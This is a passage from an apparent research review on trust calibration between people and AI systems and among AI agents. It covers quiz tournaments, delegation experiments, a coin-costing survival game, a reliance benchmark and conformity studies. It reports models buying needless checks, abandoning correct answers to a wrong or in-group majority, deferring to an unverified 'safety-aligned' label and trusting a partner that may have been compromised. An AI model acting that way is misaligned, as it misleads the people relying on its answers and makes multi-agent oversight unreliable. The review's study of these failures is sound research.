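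The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen one of their two AIs was right 59.4% of the time. At least one team member, human or AI, had the right answer in 81.2% of cases. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, so they found nearly all the right answers available and sometimes worked out one that no member had proposed. Perfectly judging which AI to follow would have given the right answer only 77.6% of the time.

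This is strong synergy by a demanding standard, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The question writers had looked for questions on which people and AI have different strengths. The players were experts who cared about winning, and they could watch their AI teammates succeed and fail for about two hours. Conditions in most workplaces are less favorable. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that people are incapable of using a stronger partner well.

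In the other part of the game, the players also had to decide whether to let an AI act without review. Any player or AI could interrupt a question to answer it, and a wrong answer lost the team points and its chance at the question. Teams could mute an AI to stop it from interrupting. The researchers estimated that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. Those teams got 79% of the benefit available to someone who knew in advance how each AI would do. But 73% of the muting decisions came too late, often after the AI had lost the team points. One team did mute an AI immediately, after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a question about Christ.

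### How people learn what an AI can do

Slow reactions like these also appear in experiments that control how often the AI is right. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people ten rounds each of three tasks. The AI's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time at correcting grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about images. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI do it, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

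Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 60% of the time, and holds this view as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier answers. One error should lower the estimate to about 55%, but a typical participant would have lowered it only to about 57%. If a supplier swaps in a worse model, people who learn at this rate will rely on it for too long.

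People also carried their expectations from one task into the next. Each additional 10 points in someone's estimate at the end of one task went with an estimate about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the AI was the same each time, and someone who has seen it fail at grammar has some reason to doubt its travel plans. But general-purpose AI systems are often much better at one task than another, so performance on one can easily mislead people about the next.

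People's decisions to hand work over to the AI depended on both their trust in it and their confidence in themselves. With the other held constant, a 10-point increase in trust in the AI raised the odds of handing over by about 21%, while a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. A manager who overrates their own skill may therefore under-use a reviewer agent even if they judge the agent accurately.

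Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, asked whether some errors damage trust more than others. Their 577 participants first watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The auction rules made it best to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them.

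The table compares their average bids with those of a hypothetical risk-neutral bidder who starts with a uniform prior, as in the earlier formula for learning from a track record.

| Failures in ten diagrams | Imaginary bidder | Average actual bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.42 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.33 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

More failures lowered the bids, but by much less than they lowered the tool's value. People greatly undervalued the good tool and priced the bad one about right. Some of the gap may be unrelated to trust in the tool. Participants had to write their own instructions for it and may have doubted that they could, or they may have disliked gambling.

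The average bid was $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be chance. This surprised Anthis and colleagues, who had expected people to be put off by a machine that fails where a person would not. They suggest that trust may depend on whether people can see the pattern in a machine's failures, not on whether the pattern resembles a human one.

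### Expertise and finished-looking work

In all these experiments, people could soon learn whether the AI had been right, but real work often doesn't provide that feedback. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a technology company half an hour to work with an AI agent on a task from a real hiring test. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that did not record who had left.

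Left to itself, the agent would fill this gap by inventing a rule for who leaves, then predict the result from the same information the rule used, so the predictions' accuracy of more than 90% was meaningless. Fifteen participants got as far as a trained model. Eleven of those models had this fault, and none of the eleven participants, four of whom were experts, noticed it.

Participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI more were more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their results were no better. Participants' statements about delegating were also a poor guide to what they did. Seven of the twelve novices were less involved in the work than they had said they would be.

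Experts understood their own analyses better than novices did, scoring 51% against 22% on questions about them. However, only two of the eight experts had a complete working program at the end, compared with six of the twelve novices. Expertise did not protect those who left everything to the agent, and three experts scored zero for understanding. The study had 20 participants, all from one company, so it can only suggest hypotheses, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. It does show how over-trust can last a whole session when the output looks finished and nothing contradicts it.

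### Showing the AI's confidence

The simplest remedy is to display the AI's confidence, so that people know which answers to doubt. In the 2024 meta-analysis, experiments that did this did not have significantly better results than the others.

One possible reason comes from the quiz tournaments, where going by the AIs' stated confidence was hardly better than tossing a coin when the players and the AIs disagreed. For example, when asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen, correctly, with 87%. The players seem to have realised that stated confidence was a poor guide, because they cited it as the reason for only 2.2% of their decisions.

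A confidence percentage is easy to display, but making it useful takes more effort, because someone has to test each AI on the kind of work it will do and adjust its percentages to match the results. In a team with several AIs, 90% also has to mean the same thing for every AI.

The quiz players relied far more on whether the two AIs agreed, which they gave as the reason for 54.8% of their decisions. This often helped them, but like any vote, it can fail when the partners make the same mistakes. Overall, the players gave up a correct answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but they did so more than 10% of the time when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

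### Explaining the advice

The evidence that explanations help is mixed, though they ought to help more than a percentage because a person can check the reasoning. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations than from AI that did not (p = 0.002), but this was another of the many uncorrected tests, and the gains were measured against people working alone. Generative AI may give more useful explanations than older systems, which often just highlighted words. The experiments with explanations may also have used better AI.

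Bobko, Hirshfield and Eloy built a test bed for human-agent teams that lets them vary an agent's reliability and its transparency about its work. Greater reliability led to higher trust, as it should. Greater transparency was associated with better-calibrated trust, a lower workload and a better mood. The lower workload matters because the usual worry about explanations is that they give people more to read. The results cover how people felt and how much they trusted the agent, so they don't yet show that the team did better work.

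Explanations can also make people trust an AI too much. Researchers suspected this in the law-school test experiment described earlier, though the over-reliance there did little harm. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations led people to accept slightly more wrong advice, but the increase in right advice accepted was larger, so the explanations helped overall. If an AI's explanations were equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong, they would only make people more trusting.

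Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation to see which predicted that the AI was right and which predicted that players would choose its answer. The best predictors of a right answer were that the explanation showed an understanding of the question and that its reasoning was coherent. Players were more likely to choose the AI's answer when the explanation contained quotations or used the same words as the question. Pointing to specific evidence in the question was the only feature that ranked high on both lists. Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations did this, though an AI that cites good evidence may also be better in other ways.

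All of this assumes the reader knows enough to judge the explanation. One designer in the study by Ma and colleagues admitted not understanding the agent's output but said, "I will keep reading". Another read most of it aloud. Both submitted work that scored 38% for validity.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A third remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they have to think about the case themselves. Many experiments on advice already work this way, but mainly because the researchers need the first answer to measure reliance. The quiz players, for example, always answered first, so we can't tell how well they would have done without this step.

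Their results also show a drawback. Players who started with a wrong answer usually switched when an AI offered the right one, failing to do so only 3.9% of the time. But if one of the two AIs shared their mistake, they kept the wrong answer in 64.5% of cases. People who already have an answer are tempted to treat agreement as confirmation. Similarly, the clinicians reading MRI scans in the studies described earlier were much more likely to keep a wrong first answer than to change it after correct advice.

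The main drawback is time, since the person does the work that the AI was meant to save. In the study of professionals, five participants explored the data and broke the problem down themselves before letting the agent build anything, while nine pasted the instructions straight into the agent.

| Approach to planning | Completeness of the work | Validity of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Explored and broke the problem down first (5 people) | 18% | 65% |
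| Pasted in the instructions (9 people) | 82% | 51% |

Four of the five who explored first were experts, which may explain the higher validity, and with more time they might have caught up on completeness. A release manager with three hundred changes to approve cannot decide first on every one. Deciding first makes more sense for the few changes where an error would be very harmful, and the threshold rule would require a check on those anyway.

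### Training people on a system's limits

The last remedy is to warn people in advance that the AI will make mistakes. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) tested this remedy with 30 teams that flew a simulated, remotely piloted aircraft and photographed targets on the ground. Two participants in each team planned the route and took the photographs. They believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a researcher in another room following a script.

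Each team received one of three kinds of training, followed by five 40-minute missions:

- *Calibration training* told participants that the pilot was still in development and prone to malfunctions, and that they would need to be persistent. During a practice mission it was slow to reply, and a researcher prompted them to send the message again.
- *Coordination training* did not aim at trust. During the practice mission, the pilot passed on or asked for important information after 20 seconds and not the usual 60, to get the team into the habit of sharing it early.
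- *Control training* covered only the basics of the task.

In the later missions, the pilot sometimes failed. It misunderstood messages, for instance, or flew towards an enemy position after a simulated cyberattack while reporting that it was on course. At other times the equipment failed, and screens lost their data.

The warnings affected trust. After the fifth mission, teams with calibration training agreed more strongly with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than the other teams did, but they did not differ on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, benevolence and integrity. The warnings were meant to help teams deal with the pilot's failures, but they did not. Teams with *coordination* training overcame more of those failures than the control teams and photographed targets faster, although they reported less trust in the pilot than the teams that had been warned. No training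 helped with the equipment failures.

Johnson and colleagues describe the warned teams' trust as more robust, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was better calibrated. The pilot failed in the same ways in all three groups, so the warned teams may have trusted it too much, or the other teams too little. People who expect failures may also dismiss them when they should be on their guard.

The set-up also limited how useful calibrated trust could be. The pilot alone could steer the aircraft, so a team that rightly distrusted the pilot could only keep sending messages. A warning should be more useful to people who can check the machine's work, do it themselves or give it to someone else. Each team experienced only three pilot failures, so a modest benefit could also have gone unnoticed. Still, both kinds of training took no longer than the control training and changed only some slides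 and the pilot's behaviour in one practice mission.

### When one machine's failure lowers trust in the others

A person who works with several machines has to keep track of each one's reliability. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) distinguishes two ways to respond when one machine fails. Suppose a car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car at a distance from the one ahead, stops working properly. A driver with *component-specific trust* loses faith only in the cruise control, while a driver with *system-wide trust* also starts to doubt the car's other automated functions.

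In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people watch two gauges while tracking a moving target, as in a drone mission. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to form a single impression of the whole system rather than judge each aid separately. The simulation with four drones described earlier had a similar result. But in an experiment with three automated tasks that looked different and did different things, trust fell only in the one that became less reliable.

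More recent experiments have extended the question to algorithms and chatbots. According to Biswas and colleagues, *One Bad Apple* (2024) found that people who had seen one algorithm perform badly were less willing to use other, unrelated ones. In the first study of *The AI Double Standard* (2024), which concerns morals rather than competence, participants judged a chatbot or a human assistant that had done something immoral or something neutral. Biswas and colleagues report that people held one AI's bad behaviour against AIs in general more than they held one person's against people in general. One likely reason is that AI systems seem more alike to us than people do.

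A human colleague's mistakes may not reduce trust in the AI they work with. In the part of *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) in which a human expert had AI support, 219 participants trusted the expert less after an error, but their trust in the AI, and in the expert and AI as a team, did not change significantly. The study did not test whether trust fell more for the expert than for the AI, so the difference is only suggestive. In the related *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants also lost trust in human advisers who made errors, and the loss did not differ significantly whether an AI stepped in before the error, after it or not at all.

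None of these experiments measured how the failure of one present-day AI agent affects people's reliance on the others they are working with. The quiz tournaments come closest, and they suggest component-specific trust. Teams tended to pick the AIs that performed best, most clearly in the in-person tournament. When their two AIs disagreed on hard questions, the share of times they chose the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. They could mute an AI for answering too hastily and still consult it later. But they could track each AI's record by name, got quick feedback and had a strong reason to compare the AIs. A manager who receives one merged report from five agents has none of these advantages and may have little choice but to trust or distrust the whole system.

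System-wide trust is sometimes reasonable. If the writing agent and the reviewer agent run on the same model, a security hole that one of them missed is a good reason to check whether the other would miss it too. But when two gauges fail for unrelated reasons, a fault in one is no evidence of a fault in the other. How much a fault in one machine should lower trust in the others depends on how much they have in common, which their users often don't know. AI agents that rely on one another face the same problem. Chen found that some models re-check only the partner that failed, while others trust the whole team less.

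## Experiments on trust between AI agents

AI agents that work together must repeatedly decide whether to check what their partners send them. Researchers can study these decisions closely because they can control how reliable a partner is, run the same model with and without a memory of that partner, and sometimes calculate the best choice.

### A game in which checking costs a coin

Chen measures trust with a survival game. Four agents must escape from a room, and the password has four parts, each the answer to a small arithmetic puzzle. An agent knows only its own puzzle. For the other three, it can see which teammates have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see and solve a teammate's puzzle, or volunteer a full password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody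 volunteers, one agent dies at random. Agents that escape score one point for each coin they have left, and agents that die score nothing.

Three of the agents are copies of the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script, so Chen controls when D is right. The agents play a series of games and carry a running summary from one to the next. For comparison, Chen also runs the same model without any information from earlier games. A naturally cautious model will check a lot in both cases, so the difference between the two shows the effect of the team's record.

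| Model | Checks per game without memory | With memory, D always right | Change | With memory, D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

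The four more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60–85% when D was always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is unclear, because the drop is statistically significant in the paper's main table but not in its appendix.

These figures include checks on every teammate. Without memory, only about 7% of GPT-5.1's checks were on D, so nearly all of the reduction in its checks came from checking the other copies of itself less. The totals therefore measure trust in a team that works well more than trust in D.

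A rough calculation suggests that cutting back on checks was sensible. A volunteer with four coins who doubts only D's answer can check it and escape with three coins, or skip the check and risk all four. Skipping the check leaves more coins on average if D is right more than 75% of the time. With a uniform prior on D's accuracy, three games with correct answers from D are enough to raise the estimate above 75%.

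### Where suspicion falls after a failure

When D failed in the first game and was right in the next ten, some models singled it out. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its later checks at D, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, up from 3% without memory. Opus and Sonnet aimed about a quarter of their checks at D, the same share as without memory. Chen says these two re-checked the whole team.

That description fits Opus, which made about 0.8 more checks per game than when D was always right. Roughly half of the extra checks went to teammates that had never failed. The description fits Sonnet less well, since Sonnet checked no more after D's early failure than when D was always right.

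Some general suspicion is reasonable in this game, because nobody tells the agents that D was wrong. They must infer this from two conflicting answers to the same puzzle or from the death of a volunteer, and a death shows only that some part of the password was wrong. Over the next ten games, though, checking the others was mostly wasteful, since D's script was unrelated to their work.

Both models also checked D more when its two failures came close together. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when D had failed in games 1 and 2, but 24% when D had failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. Under the beta formula, two failures count the same whenever they occur. Adding a forgetting factor should produce the opposite of what the models did, because the second of the spread-out failures is more recent.

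Chen suggests that the agents remember a partner as a short story. Two failures in a row lead them to conclude that "D is unreliable", while two isolated ones rarely lead to so firm a conclusion. A more charitable explanation is that a run of failures can be a sign of a lasting fault, such as a bad software update, whereas isolated errors look like ordinary slips. That would justify checking D heavily at first, but not after D had been right for several games in a row.

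The comparison is slightly flawed because it uses only the games in which D was right, and when the failures were spread out, three of those nine games came before the second failure. This can't explain Sonnet's result. Even if Sonnet had never checked D in those three games, D's share of its checks in the other six would have averaged only about 36%.

When agent D failed after a good early record, some models checked it less than if it had failed at the start, and others checked it more. Chen compared cases in which D failed twice at the start with cases in which it failed twice after three correct games. In the last three games, Opus directed 55% of its checks at D in the first case and 39% in the second. For GPT-5.1, the shares were 82% and 92%. An operator who replaces the model in a team may therefore also change which partners remain under suspicion, and for how long.

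### The model that kept checking

GPT-5.1 came first and Gemini 2.5 Flash came last in every version of the game. In the versions where D sometimes failed, Flash made 5.6 checks per game and survived 44% of the time, while GPT-5.1 made 1.9 checks and survived 84% of the time. Flash also volunteered a password about half as often. Rounds in which nobody volunteered caused 99% of its deaths, and wrong passwords caused 1%.

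Models that check heavily are at a disadvantage in the game because each check uses up a coin that would have counted towards their score. The game also penalises delay, and indecision caused most of the deaths for every model, including 68% of GPT-5.1's. A model can score well without learning to trust. When D was always right, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Opus (3.44 against 3.39), although it cut its checks much less because it had never checked much. Flash may simply be reluctant to commit to an answer.

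Still, Flash's results are a reason not to require agents to check everything when delay is harmful. A model's score with a reliable partner also poorly predicted how well it would do with an unreliable one. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched GPT-5.1 when D was always right, but fell to second-last when D's two failures were spread out.

The experiment is small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures, so Chen treats differences between models as descriptive. The puzzles are one- and two-digit arithmetic. D can't react to being checked, whereas a real partner might work harder or ask for help. Chen does not calculate an optimal strategy, so the results show that most of the models responded to a partner's record but not whether they responded by the right amount.

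### Scoring reliance against the best possible choice

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about imperfect partners. The prompt gives each partner's chance of success and what each action costs and reveals. The researchers can therefore calculate which choice has the lowest expected total cost, including its effect on later decisions, and judge the model's choice against it.

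In one scenario, an agent has three jobs to complete: a small job of type X, a job of type Y and a large job of type X. It can give each job to a partner or pay for a backup that always succeeds. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at X. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, making it good or weak with equal probability.

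Suppose the partner succeeds at the first job. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%. The possible reset lowers this to

$$0.6 \times 0.875 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.725$$

and the partner's chance of success on the last job is then

$$0.9 \times 0.725 + 0.3 \times 0.275 = 0.735$$

A failure on the last job costs 12, so delegating it loses 3.18 on average, which is less than the backup's price of 3.50. If the partner fails the first job, the same steps give a 51% chance of success and an expected loss of 5.88, so the backup is better. The result of the Y job should not affect the last decision, because ability at Y does not predict ability at X.

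The table shows how seven models did. The last two columns cover particular kinds of mistake.

| Model | Scenarios with all three choices optimal | Needless tests bought (out of 32) | First choice best in the long run (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
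| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

The first column exaggerates some of the differences. An answer that the scoring program couldn't read counted as an error and ended the scenario. DeepSeek lost 82 of its 972 decisions this way, and Qwen lost 98. On the decisions it made, DeepSeek had the second-lowest excess cost. Most mistakes were also fairly minor. Haiku had the highest excess cost, and its choices lost on average 8% of the difference between the best and worst available actions.

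### Responding to evidence by the wrong amount

Chu and Huang also tested whether models respond to evidence at all. They wrote 36 pairs of histories, most of which differed only in what the partner had done. The best next choice differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and was the same in the other five. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice whenever the best choice changed and kept it whenever the best choice stayed the same, but both of its choices were optimal in only 31 of the 36 pairs.

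One pair of cases concerned contracts. A partner has worked under a default contract and has either passed or failed a quality check. The best choice is to keep the default contract after a pass, and after a failure to switch to a performance contract, which costs more but can bring extra effort. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the performance contract after a pass and a still more protective guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to be more cautious after a failure, but they paid for too much protection in both cases.

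Chen's measure would not detect this mistake. A model that checks a reliable partner 60% less than a stranger may still check twice as often as it should, or far too rarely. People make a similar mistake. In the delegation experiment by Biswas and colleagues, for example, participants updated their estimates too little.

### Tests that cannot change the decision

In 74 of the scenarios, a model works with two partners and may later replace one of them. Before the work starts, the model can pay for a test of either partner. In 32 of these scenarios, the best choice is to skip the test, but six of the seven models often bought one anyway.

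The models bought 108 needless tests in total. For 61 of these, the value of information was zero, so they did not lower later costs.

The models' choices of whom to test were sensible in one respect. In 107 of the 108 cases, they tested the partner that was certain to stay, and what they learned would remain true for the rest of the task. Their choices evidently depended on whether the information would last, but not on whether they would use it.

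Other tests had some value but cost more than they saved. In one scenario, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test one of its sources. If the team makes the best choices afterwards, its expected total cost is 10.009 without the test and 10.262 with it. Excluding the fee, the cost with the test would be 9.962, so the information saves about 0.046 and buying it leaves the team about 0.25 worse off. The test would be worth buying only if it cost less than about 0.046, or if all the other costs in the scenario were more than about six and a half times as large.

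Six of the seven models bought this test. Gemini 3.8 Flash then saw the source succeed and made the best choice at every later step. The job's outcome alone doesn't reveal this kind of waste, so finding it requires comparing the price of checks with the decisions they change.

Skipping every test would also be a mistake, because one of the tests was worth buying in the other 42 scenarios. Haiku skipped it in eight of these and Qwen in five.

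### Learning from ordinary work

An agent can also learn about its partners by giving them work and seeing how well they do it. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice has a slightly worse immediate result but reveals information that improves later decisions.

In one example, an agent with two advisers must choose a route three times. At the first choice, reserving both advisers' routes has an expected immediate cost of 1.837, which is 0.023 lower than the 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But an agent that reserves both learns only that at least one route worked, not whose, so it knows less about which adviser to follow next time. Over all three choices, the expected cost is 9.282 if the agent starts by reserving both routes, about 0.60 higher than the 8.681 if it starts by relying on one adviser.

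Sonnet 5 made the better long-term choice in only one of the 15 scenarios, and Haiku in none. Sonnet could recognise the value of information when the prompt presented it as a separate purchase. Chu and Huang compared seven of the scenarios with versions in which the agent could buy an audit of its partner's work. Sonnet correctly bought the audit in all seven versions, but it never divided the work differently to learn the same thing in the original scenarios.

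The release manager in the software team would have the same problem if a program merged two reviewer agents' reports into a single list. Keeping the reports separate takes almost no effort and gives the manager the record needed later.

The models made similar mistakes when deciding which partner to help. In an assembly task, help would raise one partner's success rate from 69% to about 85% and the other's from 55% to about 78%. Sonnet helped the second partner, whose success rate would rise more, but helping the first would have led to a lower expected cost (12.39 against 14.31) because the first partner's work matters more later on.

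### What exact probabilities can fix

A model might choose badly because it misjudges how reliable a partner is, or because it judges this correctly but picks the wrong action. To separate these causes, Chu and Huang repeated 24 of the scenarios and told the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, calculated from the rules and what had happened so far.

This helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones. Haiku corrected six of eight and made five new ones. Qwen seemed to improve most, from 12 fully optimal scenarios to 20, but mainly because it gave fewer unreadable answers. The seven models gave valid answers both times for 396 decisions, of which 18 improved and 10 got worse.

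The probabilities can correct a wrong belief about the partner, but the model still has to work out what each action would cost and reveal. In the job scenario above, the extra information is four probabilities, one for each combination of ability at X and ability at Y. To find the chance that the partner is good at X, the model has to add two of them (0.5075 and 0.2175). It must then calculate the partner's chance of success and compare the expected loss with the price of the backup.

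The new mistakes are harder to explain. The extra numbers may have distracted the models or led them to a different method. The mistakes could also be due to chance, because the researchers ran each scenario only once and a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Even without the extra information, some right decisions would probably have become wrong and some wrong ones right.

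The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes trust difficult. Its rules give the odds, and each scenario ends after three decisions. In real work, an agent has to estimate the odds itself, and a partner's reliability may change without warning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score shows that a language model can work out how much to rely on a partner when it has all the facts, but not that it can find those facts itself.

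### When everyone else agrees

An agent often has no record of its partners and sees only their answers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tests how models respond when seven other participants all give the same wrong answer. It adapts a 1950s experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given an obviously wrong answer. People went along with the actors about 32% of the time.

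Researchers tested 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's conformity experiment. When the other participants had no group labels, the models gave up their own answer for the majority's wrong one in 13.3% of trials. The researchers then told each model that it belonged to a group, and labelled the other participants as members of the same group or a different one.

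| Type of group | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary colours (blue and green) | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

All of these rates differ significantly from 13.3% except the 11.8% for human majorities and the 16.4% for majorities from the model's own family. The average effects are much smaller than in a 1990 study of people, in which conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and fell to 8% when it did not.

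A colour assigned at random is unrelated to whether an agent is right, so it should not affect whom a model follows. A model's family is somewhat informative, but since related models are more likely to share errors, it should lead models to follow their own family less. Instead, the models tended to follow their own family more.

A single dissenter who gave the right answer did little to reduce the language models' conformity. In Asch's experiment with people, one such ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, an ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%. Adding a correct reviewer from a different supplier could therefore make the other agents more likely to agree on a wrong answer.

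When the models reasoned step by step before answering, conformity to an unlabelled majority fell to 6.7%, and most of the effects of labels disappeared. Conformity averaged 8.1% when the majority came from the model's own group and 5.6% when it came from the other group, and neither rate differed significantly from 6.7%. Colours still had a small effect, and an ally from the model's own group now helped the model resist a wrong majority from the other group.

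In a test without step-by-step reasoning, the researchers also labelled the other participants as "safety-aligned" or not. Conformity was 19.6% when the wrong majority had this credential and 6.2% when it didn't. A credential can justify trust only if somebody has verified it, and these models had only the label.

### Resisting bad answers and accepting good ones

In the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, the majority was always wrong, so any reason to ignore it improved the result. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, also tested how models respond when the majority is right. Four small open-weight models first answered a question alone, then saw six simulated peers' answers and answered again. When all six peers were wrong, the models abandoned a correct answer 62.9% of the time. When all six were right, the models corrected a wrong answer 51.5% of the time.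 By the measures used for human reliance, their relative AI reliance was 51.5% and their relative self-reliance was 37.1%. Like Ben in the earlier example, they switched more often when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

Qu and colleagues present the difference as much larger by comparing both figures with a condition in which the peers disagreed. In that condition, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. Unanimous wrong peers raised the first rate by 47.3 percentage points, while unanimous right peers raised the second by 18.8.

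That comparison is uneven, however, because the right answer already had the most support in the mixed condition, where three peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Switching to six wrong peers therefore changed the evidence more than switching to six right ones. The questions that a model first got wrong were also probably harder, and the peers gave no reasons that might have helped it correct its mistake.

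The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | Abandoned a right answer when all peers were wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when all peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |

Qwen followed unanimous peers almost every time, and Gemma hardly ever did. Gemma would look much better in a test where the majority was always wrong, but it also ignored nearly all the correct answers that could have helped it. Neither model's reliance on its peers depended much on whether they were right. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) likewise reports that language models struggle to resist others' errors and to correct their own mistakes with others' answers.

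Qu and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful changes only when all the peers were wrong, and that asking models to reflect before giving a final answer made them less likely to change their answers at all. Soffer and colleagues note that reasoning in those experiments also made models less likely to accept a *correct* majority. Part of the drop from 13.3% to 6.7% may therefore reflect a general tendency to disregard peers, although reasoning also helped the models solve more of the tasks themselves.

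The conformity rates in the two studies are not directly comparable because the models, questions and procedures differ. For instance, Qu and colleagues showed each model its own first answer and asked it to reconsider. Both studies used small or medium-sized models, which are much weaker than the strongest current ones. In the work on expert teams, groups performed worse because they averaged their experts' views with those of other members. Conformity can do even more harm, because when an agent gives up a correct answer, none of that answer reaches the final result.

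### Training agents to use a partner's record

An agent that can't judge an answer may still be able to tell which peer is usually right. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) first tested whether models use such information. They gave small models two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and a record of both peers' answers to five earlier questions. They then trained the models by rewarding correct final answers.

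On mathematics problems, one of these models scored 86.5% when it could also read its peers' reasoning. The researchers then reversed the peers' roles for the final question, so that the peer with the good record was wrong. The model's score fell only to 81.1%, when it should have fallen much further if the model had been relying on the record. The model had learned to pick the more convincing argument and largely ignored who had made it. When both peers were wrong, it scored 48.7%, compared with 64.9% for a version trained without peers and answering alone.

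To fix this, Zhou and colleagues split the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the record and writes a profile of each peer. In the second, it sees the new question, the peers' answers and the profiles, but not the record. The model must therefore judge the peers before it can be swayed by their latest arguments. In training, they also rewarded the model for naming the more reliable peer. Its score on the mathematics problems rose to 100%.

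A harder test used four peers, one always right and the other three giving answers with deliberate errors. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 90% to 100% with the two-stage method, without special training. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that had received the training improved from 45% to 50%, still below the 52.5% it scored alone. The test had only 40 questions, so each was worth 2.5 percentage points. The setup also made high scores easier to reach, because an agent could score 100% by copying the peer that was always right.

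The method can make a model rely too heavily on a partner's history, which the models had previously given too little weight. When the researchers reversed the peers' roles again, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash fell by more than 40% because it trusted the peer with the good record, which was now out of date. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a once-reliable partner may fail or come under someone else's control. To use records safely, an agent would also need to notice when a partner's new work no longer fits them, for example by auditing some of it at random.

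### Scoring messages

Another approach is to judge each message on its own merits. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways a message can be unreliable: it may be false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The researchers created over 20,000 sample messages, most with exactly one of these faults, and looked at how a language model processed them.

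Their method uses *attention weights*, numbers inside a language model that determine how strongly each part of a text influences what comes next. Faulty messages tended to produce higher weights than sound ones, and different faults produced different patterns. The researchers trained a simple statistical classifier for each fault to recognise its pattern. A separate program can then score every message before it reaches another agent.

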